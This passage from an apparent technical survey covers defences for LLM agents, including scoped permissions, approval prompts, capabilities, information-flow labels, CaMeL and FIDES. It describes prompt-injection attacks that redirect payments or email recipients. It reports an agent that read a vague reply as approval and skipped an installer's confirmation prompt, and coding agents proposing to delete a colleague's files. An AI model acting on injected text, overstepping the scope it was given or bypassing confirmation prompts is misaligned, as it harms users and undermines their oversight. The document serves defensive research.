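Language models make many errors in this translation even when the requirements are written to be translated into policies. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote policies directly got fewer than one in six of 372 requirements fully right. Usually it produced no policy, which is inconvenient but safe if the system blocks everything by default.

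The errors in the policies the direct method did write are more worrying. A pipeline that split the work into steps did better on the 77 requirements for which both methods produced a policy. Five of these needed an ownership condition, such as letting people edit only their own records. The direct method included it in two cases and the pipeline in all five. The sample is small, but a missing ownership condition gives people access to other people's data.

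Users also sometimes leave ownership out of their requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied three programming agents in which a second model decides whether each action falls within the user's request. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files they meant. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the second model approved.

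On 128 operations tasks of this kind, the checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93 per cent in Codex and 80 per cent in Qwen Code. The researchers then had the checkers judge the same actions again, with and without an added sentence in each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
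|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger checking models did not reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the checkers had no access to them. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

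The added sentences came from the same answer key that defined which actions were out of scope. The experiment therefore shows how much a complete request would help, but real users would have to think of the restrictions themselves. Users can reduce out-of-scope proposals by naming the target directly. When they did, at most 3 per cent of requests led to such a proposal, compared with 31 per cent of the vaguest requests for two of the agents and 75 per cent for Codex.

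### Asking the user

If a request leaves something open, the harness can prompt the user to clarify it. These prompts are subject to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "psychological acceptability", which requires a protection mechanism to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to disable burdensome mechanisms or never adopt them.

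Approval prompts easily become a burden. After seeing too many, users tend to accept them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users, of whom 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

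Reading an approval prompt does not always help, since in 31 of the 290 reports the prompt gave too little information about what would happen. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A system that learned its policy from past approvals could therefore become too permissive.

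Approval given in conversation can be ambiguous. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been discussing some software with a researcher, who replied "Continué", meaning "go on". The agent answered that it would install the software "with your approval", and began at once. When the installer displayed a confirmation prompt, the agent restarted it with an option to skip the prompt, and installed 107 skills. A button to approve a specific action would have avoided the misunderstanding.

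Users could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had flagged. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

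| | Every action | Flagged actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote its own rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. The difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. No real money was at stake, and some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Still, these users had to make the decisions that their rules were supposed to settle.

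Fewer and better prompts are possible. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84 per cent fewer prompts in Claude Code when a sandbox automatically allowed actions within its limits. This approach depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, a formally defined policy and deterministic enforcement. The commercial agents they examined tended to either prompt often or leave the decision to a model that users could barely inspect or control.

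### What the plumber's customer can set in advance

The request to pay the plumber's invoice supports a fairly tight policy. It mentions one invoice and one reply, and the plumber's email address is in the user's contacts. If she expects the bill to be under £400, she can add that limit:

```
allow search_inbox
allow pay(account, amount)   if amount ≤ 400 and no payment made yet
allow send_email(to, text)   if to = plumber's saved address and no email sent yet
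```

The monitor needs a counter to enforce the last two rules, because Conseca and Progent, as published, check each call's arguments without tracking earlier calls. With the counter, an injected instruction cannot make the assistant send her contacts to a stranger or pay several bills.

The account number is missing because it appears only in the two invoices. Progent could fill it in with an update after the assistant reads them. If the policy model picks the attacker's number, the policy changes from "any account" to "the attacker's account". Progent applies this change automatically because it narrows the policy. The monitor then blocks payment to the real plumber, and the attacker still gets paid even though monotonic confinement holds throughout.

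If the policy started with no permitted accounts, the update would expand its permissions, and the user would have to approve the change by judging an account number she has never seen. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that stay within the task's least privilege as outside Progent's scope. The policy still limits her loss to one payment of £400, however persuasive the false invoice is.

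## Capabilities and the confused deputy problem

The policy for the plumber's invoice did not restrict the account number, so the attacker could choose the account while the assistant supplied the permission to pay. Operating systems have long had the same problem, in which one party names a resource, another has the right to use it, and the system combines the name with the right even though nobody with that right wanted the result.

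### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded which language features people used in a file there, (SYSX)STAT.
2. To make this possible, the operating system gave the compiler a licence to write any file in its own directory.
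3. A user who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the debugging file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

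The user could name the file but did not have permission to write to it. The compiler did, and it had no way to indicate to the operating system that it was writing on the user's behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources and could not keep them separate.

The obvious fixes do not work well. Having the compiler refuse names in other directories would have blocked output that users had good reason to send there. Refusing only the name (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. This stopped the attack, but some programs needed more than two hats, and the system also had to protect things other than files.

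### A name and a right in one reference

Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1965) had already described a different arrangement, in which a program needs a capability to open a file and cannot just give the file's name. *Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn with the word "capability". Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* describes a capability as a reference that indivisibly combines the designation of an object, the permission to access it and the means of doing so.

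In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output passes it a second capability, for the output file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, so the compiler does not have to inspect file names.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the original confused deputy problem to ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file by name, the kernel checks whether the account running the program has permission, without the program specifying which permission to use.

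Two Unix commands for copying a file illustrate the difference:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the command `cp a b`, cp receives two file names and must open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < a > b`, the shell opens both files first and passes cat the open connections. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) points out that cat therefore needs access only to those two files, although Unix runs both programs with all the user's authority. The permissions a program needs depend on whether it must open files by name itself.

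### Attenuation

The holder of a capability can also pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. For example, someone who can read and write a file can hand out a read-only reference. A holder who may want to withdraw access later can hand out a forwarder, a small program that relays requests until the holder disables it. Everyone who received access through the forwarder then loses that access.

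*DelegateGuard*, a system by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), applies attenuation to agents that delegate subtasks to other agents. A capability there lists a purpose, the labels of data the holder may move, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and a delegation depth, which limits how many more times agents can pass it on. An agent can create a child capability c from a parent p only if

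purpose(c) lies within purpose(p)
labels(c) ⊆ labels(p)
operations(c) ⊆ operations(p)
destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p)
depth(c) < depth(p)

Suppose an agent that summarises a confidential contract can read and transform the text, send results to the user or to internal systems, and delegate these rights. It can give a formatting agent the right to transform the text and send it to the user. If a clause planted in the contract makes the summarising agent try to add an outside web address as a destination, the monitor rejects the new capability before the formatting agent starts work.

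### Reference by description

Capabilities solve the compiler's problem as long as the deputy keeps each capability tied to the purpose it was given for, a condition Miller and colleagues stress. They compare this to labelling each key on arrival, and warn that a deputy who tries every key in a lock can still be confused. In a compiler, the program code ties each capability to its purpose. One line writes statistics through the first capability, another writes debugging output through the second, and no input can swap them.

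A language model has no such line of code. When the user says "the plumber", the model works out whom that description fits from the text in its context window. Like cp, the assistant receives a name and has to find what it refers to, but some of the text it searches may come from an attacker.

Unforgeability does not help with this. A harness can keep its capabilities in a table outside the context window and give the model only short names for them, such as "payee 1" and "payee 2". The model then cannot create a capability by inventing a name, because the name would not be in the table. But if the assistant can pay both the plumber and the landlord, an email could still lead the model to use a genuine capability wrongly, by sending the plumber's payment to "payee 2", the landlord.

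### Rights the user lacks and intentions the attacker borrows

Researchers use "confused deputy" for two situations that need different remedies. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the term for an agent with rights that its user lacks. If R is the set of pairs (s, t) in which s may access t, the attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

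(user, target) ∉ R  and  (agent, target) ∈ R

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. The remedy is to intersect the two sets of permissions. The agent can then do for the employee only what both are allowed to do, which excludes reading the salaries.

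Hardy's compiler belongs here too, but if Tymshare had applied the intersection to everything the compiler did, the compiler could not have written its statistics, because users had no right to that file. The intersection must therefore apply only to what a deputy does on the user's behalf.

The plumber's invoice is different because the user may pay anyone she likes from her own account. Both she and the assistant may pay the attacker's account, so it stays in the intersection of their rights. The attacker exploits her intention to pay a plumber by presenting his own account as the plumber's, which requires no right that she lacks.

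Injections can be much more effective when they present a forbidden action as part of the user's task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests that requested the same forbidden action either bluntly or as a step the task required. With the second kind of request, the share of trials in which the model attempted the action rose from 28.3 to 100 per cent for GLM-4.7 and from 2.7 to 45.9 per cent for Mistral Large. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the share instead fell from 24 to 4 per cent in Spanish, possibly because the model handled the test's format poorly.

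Siu and colleagues class such attacks as indirect prompt injection, but their framework is inconsistent about injected instructions that serve the user's goal. They describe a user who asks an assistant to order ingredients for a recipe, and a recipe page that contains the instruction "use payment method ending in 9876". They call this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method, even though the purchase serves her goal. Yet their final formula accepts an instruction if its source is authenticated *or* the action serves the user's goal, so it would allow this purchase.

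For the invoice, the outcome then depends on whether paying a given account serves the task. The framework leaves that judgement to an oracle, an idealised function that always returns the correct answer.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

David C of the NCSC argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model, so he calls the model "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

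Nobody can guarantee that a model will not be confused, but some models are confused far more often than others, at least against a fixed set of attacks. In a comparison of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 18.9 per cent of trials on average, and 12 cheaper ones in 60.3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

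Agents also differ less from classical deputies than they seem to. Capabilities take away the power of Hardy's compiler to turn a bare name into access to a file, but the compiler is no harder to fool. A designer can restrict an agent in the same way without making the model any less confusable, and David C himself recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do.

He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In effect, the assistant could do only what both it and the writer of the text are permitted to do. The rule would stop the lookalike invoice because the attacker has no right to move money out of the user's account, but it would also block the plumber's invoice for the same reason.

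### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. By default, all three limit which tools the model can use. None of them checks whether a particular call is authorised, given its arguments, before executing it. A developer can add such a check, but one who relies on the defaults lets the model's choice of account count as permission to pay it. (The "capability gates" in the study's title are these lists of tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

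In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain accepted a call that redirected a merchant's income to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, the study's own monitor, refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written. This list works like set A of approved accounts in the payment rule and has the same gap when the payee is new.

ScopeGate also refused 48 disguised or malformed calls and 29 further unauthorised ones from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version had an ordinary software bug. It accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount of money, because checking whether NaN exceeds the limit always returns false.

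### Tests of DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. They built 45 attacks that tried to send data to an outside address, create a capability with extra rights, or use one after the user had cancelled the task. Two small open-weight models attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. If the software worked, it was certain to do so, because each attack needed a right that the capability did not contain.

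A longer test, in which agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, was more informative. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs. With DelegateGuard, data leaked in 9, and the agents completed all 45 tasks when not attacked.

In a related test with scripted agents, data leaked just as rarely with a plain list of permitted destinations as with capabilities. Capabilities did better when an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task (five cases) or tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination (five cases). The list allowed all ten actions and DelegateGuard allowed none.

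DelegateGuard gets its first capability from a trusted component that translates the user's task into permissions, so the difficulties of choosing permissions for a task remain. When the researchers added one outside address "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on cancelled capabilities.

### A recipient who is authorised and observable

All nine leaks in the longer test came from the code review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. A hijacked agent could put a secret in that comment.

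Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that monitors of this type cannot prevent such leaks. Their proposition covers any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, so that its decision is a function

f(holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination, lineage)

where lineage is the chain of capabilities back to the user. Suppose f allows the agent to post a harmless comment. Now replace the comment with a secret and leave the six inputs as they were. A function gives the same output for the same inputs, so the monitor allows the secret too, and anyone who can observe the destination can read it. A better policy over the same six inputs cannot help, short of forbidding the harmless comment as well.

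The proposition's claim about "arbitrary secret content" is too strong if the labels are reliable. A secret with its own label would change one of the inputs, so the monitor could refuse it. The proof holds only for a secret whose label already allows the agent to send it to that destination. The code review agent had such a secret because it was reviewing a still-confidential vulnerability. In one set of attacks, the agent also declared its own labels, so it could leave them off.

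The proposition does not apply to a monitor that reads the content, but such a monitor has its own drawbacks. One that searched every outgoing message for the secret stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because they involved sending the same material to people entitled to it.

In the errand, the email to the plumber is a destination of this kind. A rule that fixes only the recipient would let the assistant send him anything from the user's inbox. Since she only wants him to know that she has paid, the harness could send a fixed sentence instead of letting the model write the message.

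### Permissions that depend on the source of a value

Two other designs check where an argument came from. (CaMeL, another agent defence, also uses the term "capabilities", but for something closer to labels on data.) In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the harness issues a signed capability for each tool call. Under its banking policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The harness refuses to issue it if the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted content.

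AgentCap was tested on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark with 1,054. The table shows attack success rates.

| Benchmark | Model | No defence | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

AgentCap lowered agents' task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap stopped about as many attacks as Progent, and agents using it completed 74.88 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 59.64 per cent for Progent.

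Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o needed only a misleading reply to succeed, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or false values from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Since those last two are gaps in the policy, the zeros for GPT-5.4 are probably due partly to the model. The researchers wrote the policies knowing the benchmark's user tasks, ran each test once, and left adaptive attackers to future work.

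*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) goes further and gives each field of a tool call a single permitted source. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named software repository. Hidden text in one PDF names the attacker's repository instead. The contents of the PDFs may fill spreadsheets and the body of the report, but only the user's request may fill the repository field. The agent must point to the words in the request that it copied the repository name from, and ordinary code checks that they match.

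Across four benchmarks, their prototype, IntentCap, accepted none of 3,746 security-relevant actions that it should have refused. When the researchers treated all sources as equally trusted, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 such actions, or 94 per cent. Most of the protection therefore comes from distinguishing between sources, at least on test cases that depend on that distinction. The researchers replayed recorded actions and have not yet measured attacks on a running agent or on how sources are labelled.

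In the PDF example, the user had typed the repository's name. The plumber's customer hasn't typed an account number, and both account numbers appear only in emails from outside, so the harness would refuse both invoices under either design's rule.

### A payee from the user's contacts

The harness could instead work the way the shell does for cat, and settle whom "the plumber" means before the model opens the inbox. It could show the user the matching entries in her contacts and let her tap one. From that entry, it would create a capability to pay the plumber's saved account once, up to £400. The payment tool would then accept only this reference and an amount:

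```
pay(payee 1, 180)
```

The lookalike invoice can no longer redirect the money, because the tool has no field for an account number. The model might still copy the amount from the wrong invoice, but the money would go to the real plumber, who could refund it.

This works only if the user's contacts already include the plumber's bank details. They contain just his name and email address, so the harness can create a capability to email him but not one to pay him. The user would first have to phone him for the account number and save it in an entry that the assistant cannot edit.

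## Labels that track where data came from

A harness can refuse an account number that came from an email only if it can still trace the number to the email after the model has copied it, reformatted it or picked it out of a longer text. Information-flow control makes this possible by having ordinary code label each piece of data with its origin, work out a label for everything derived from it, and check the labels before any action with consequences.

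### Denning's lattice

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) orders labels to determine where data may go. With the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where the system needs trusted data, such as the payee field of a bank transfer. Likewise, with the labels "public" and "secret", public data may go anywhere, but secret data may not go where the public can read it.

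In a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, and the join of public and secret is secret.

Labels can also name people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list everyone who may have written a piece of data and labels that list everyone who is allowed to read it. When two pieces are combined, the join of their labels takes the union of the writers, because anyone on either list could have influenced the result. It takes the intersection of the readers, so if Ann and Bea are allowed to read one document, and Bea and Carl are allowed to read another, only Bea is allowed to read a summary of both.

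A policy then sets the most restrictive label that a tool accepts. For example, it might require a message's recipients to come from a trusted source but accept untrusted text in the body, as long as every recipient is allowed to read it.

### Biba's rule and falling privileges

Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, gives the running program a level too. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, a program that reads data below its own level drops to that data's level, and no program may write to anything above its level. The program drops because it may now be contaminated, and the ban on writing upwards stops the contamination from spreading. Under these rules, a model acting as an agent could still summarise a stranger's email after reading it, but could no longer authorise a payment.

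This is close to a rule David C passes on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it reads. His version uses a particular person's rights, while Biba's uses general integrity levels. If the model reads text from several people, the natural extension of David C's version is to leave it only the rights they all share.

Under either version, the drop must last as long as the text stays in the context window, because the email can influence every later token. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a "floating" label that enforces this. The label sums up everything a computation has observed so far, and an attempt to write to a more trusted place causes an error.

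### How labels accumulate

Label tracking works well in ordinary programs because the code shows which inputs each result uses:

```
total  = invoice_amount + bank_fee
notice = "Payment made"
```

The total's label is the join of the labels on the invoice amount and the fee. The notice depends on neither value, so it stays trusted even if the invoice is forged.

Now suppose a model reads the invoice and the fee and writes both the total and the notice. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that every input to a model can influence the output to some extent, and that this influence is hard to measure. Only the join of all the labels in the context is certain to be safe, so the notice gets the same label as the total.

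In the plumber's case, the labels grow like this. The request is public, and each email's readers are its sender and the user.

| The model reads | Possible writers of its next output | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | User | Anyone |
| The plumber's invoice | User, plumber | User, plumber |
| The lookalike invoice | User, plumber, lookalike sender | User |

The harness now has to block the payment, which is sensible until someone has checked the account number. But it also has to stop the assistant from telling the plumber "it's done", because the plumber isn't allowed to read the lookalike invoice, even though the message would have been the same if the lookalike had never arrived. If the assistant saves a note about the errand, the note's labels carry over into later sessions and apply to whatever the model writes there.

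*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for what other researchers call label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the problem can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe rules for relaxing labels.

The union of the input labels is sometimes close to correct. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in software from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs did not reach the output. Even a perfect tracker would therefore remove only about one label in eight from such calls. An agent's context is usually longer and more mixed, so it probably contains more text that a given step doesn't use.

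### Estimating which inputs a model used

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three ways to find more accurate labels. The first, quantified flow, replaces yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information the output carries from each input. The second, causal intervention, removes or changes an input and measures the effect on the output. The third examines the model's internals to describe its computation in a form that ordinary label tracking could follow. Xu and colleagues compared working methods related to all three.

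Quantified flow can underestimate an input's influence when the model is confident in its answer. One method, Geometric Information Flow, estimates how strongly small changes in an input shift the model's probabilities for the next token. The estimate contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token the model produced. If a model reads an invoice and answers "genuine" with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the factor is 0.001, so the invoice seems to have had almost no influence even though it determined the answer.

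Removing one input at a time fails when the same information appears twice. If the account number is in both an email and its attachment, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Xu and colleagues tested whether this method could distinguish a passage the model had used from an irrelevant one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 92.9 to 96.6 when the information appeared once and 54.0 to 68.8 when the prompt contained two more copies.

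Costa and colleagues describe a safer way to use such estimates, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues. Siddiqui's system identifies the messages that seem to have influenced the answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. Even if the estimate was wrong, the discarded messages can affect the new answer only by influencing which messages were kept.

The approach that has made the most progress looks inside the model. Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect a transformer's output only through later positions' attention to that input. But attention is rarely exactly zero, and they also proved that a passage that receives little attention can determine the answer. Low attention alone therefore does not justify removing a label. Their tool, Sightline, learns from examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. It then sets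 a threshold that, on average, misses only a chosen share of the inputs the model used.

With that share set at 1 per cent, Sightline removed 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4 to 37.7 per cent. On recorded AgentDojo runs of a small Qwen model, with the threshold set at 5 per cent, Sightline removed half the unnecessary labels. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past a policy against untrusted data.

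The 1 per cent is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold. The 34 calls came from attacks that were not adapted to Sightline, and an attacker could search for text that influences the model without being detected. A missing label also does more harm than the inconvenience of an unnecessary one, because it lets the attacker's text pass as trusted.

### The dual-LLM pattern

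Another group of designs leaves the inside of the model alone and restricts what each model reads. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed using two models with ordinary software, the controller, between them. A request to summarise the latest email would work like this:

1. The privileged model, which can use tools but reads only trusted text, asks for the latest email.
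2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary. The controller stores this as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email can distort the summary but cannot trigger a tool. Willison still called his own solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. The solution also gives no protection if someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text into her request.

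The CaMeL paper points out a further weakness in the pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then sends the document there without reading either the notes or the address. The attacker has changed a value that one of the actions uses, while the sequence of actions stays the same.

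### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents CaMeL, which adds labels to the dual-LLM pattern. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A policy is a function that takes the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

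Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the program is:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Which address is Bob's?", email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", text="Don't forget our meeting.")
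```

Suppose an attacker has planted a false address for Bob in that email.

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before anyone has opened the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the false address. The interpreter accepts only an email address at this point, so no other text gets through.
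4. The interpreter gives the address the same tag as the email, because the program derives one from the other.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. The false address is not on the user's list of trusted addresses, so the interpreter asks her to approve it.

The subject and text of the reminder do not get the email's tag, because the privileged model wrote them without reading the email. In an ordinary agent, they would have got it too. CaMeL still has to assume that the quarantined model's answer depends on everything that model read, but this is a single email and not the whole context. The program shows the other dependencies, as in conventional software. (The interpreter's tracking still leaks some information, which limits what anyone can prove about it.)

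### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. They also report that no injection of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

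The drop is much larger than seven percentage points for some kinds of task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a rerun of CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of them, about half as many as with the policies off. Someone also has to write these policies and keep them up to date.

The separation helps privacy because the company that runs the privileged model never receives the user's emails. Willison notes that the quarantined model, which reads them, could be a smaller one on the user's own computer.

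### FIDES

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns a result, the harness hides only the parts whose labels are more restrictive than the label of the model's context. The model might see an email's date, for example, but only a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model read it. If it opens the variable itself, its context takes on the variable's label, and the policy may then block payments for the rest of the task.

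The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The agent in the middle row keeps everything in one context and labels that context with the union of the labels on its contents.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels with a single context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
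| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The middle row shows how much label accumulation reduces performance in practice. FIDES recovers part of the loss in every environment except travel, where the policies rarely blocked the simpler agent and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

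No attack succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, although the benchmark counted three successes that the researchers inspected and judged not to be real. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the test shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A real developer has to label data without knowing which attacks will come.

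### Tasks that depend on what the text contains

Keeping the planner away from untrusted text works only if it can choose the actions without that text. Costa and colleagues define this condition exactly. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the user's emails and files contain d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works whatever they contain:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

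Forwarding the last three emails to a colleague is data independent, because the same two tool calls work for any three emails. Sending a summary of them is also data independent if a quarantined model writes the summary.

The request "If one of my last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data dependent, because the right action depends on the emails. FIDES can still handle it fairly safely by restricting the quarantined model to a yes or no answer. The planner uses that single bit to decide whether to create the event. An attacker may cause a false meeting to appear but can't pass the planner an instruction in one bit.

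A request to carry out the tasks in an email is harder, because the plan is in the untrusted text. Kim and colleagues give a similar example in which a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. If the guide comes from a fake repository, its commands may install the attacker's software. Nobody can write the right sequence of commands before reading the guide, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't contain enough information to follow it.

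Costa and colleagues classify 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data dependent, along with 10 per cent of its travel tasks, 42.9 per cent of its Slack tasks and 43.8 per cent of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, so FIDES fails them by design. A benchmark average therefore depends heavily on how many data-dependent tasks the benchmark contains.

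### Endorsement and declassification

Joining labels can only make them more restrictive, so a usable system needs deliberate exceptions. Endorsement is a decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Declassification is a decision to release a piece of secret data, for example when a user lets her assistant send the plumber a photo of her broken boiler.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that supports endorsement. Its example is an email listing ten tasks that each require a protected tool. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate calls. If she endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten tasks after that one decision.

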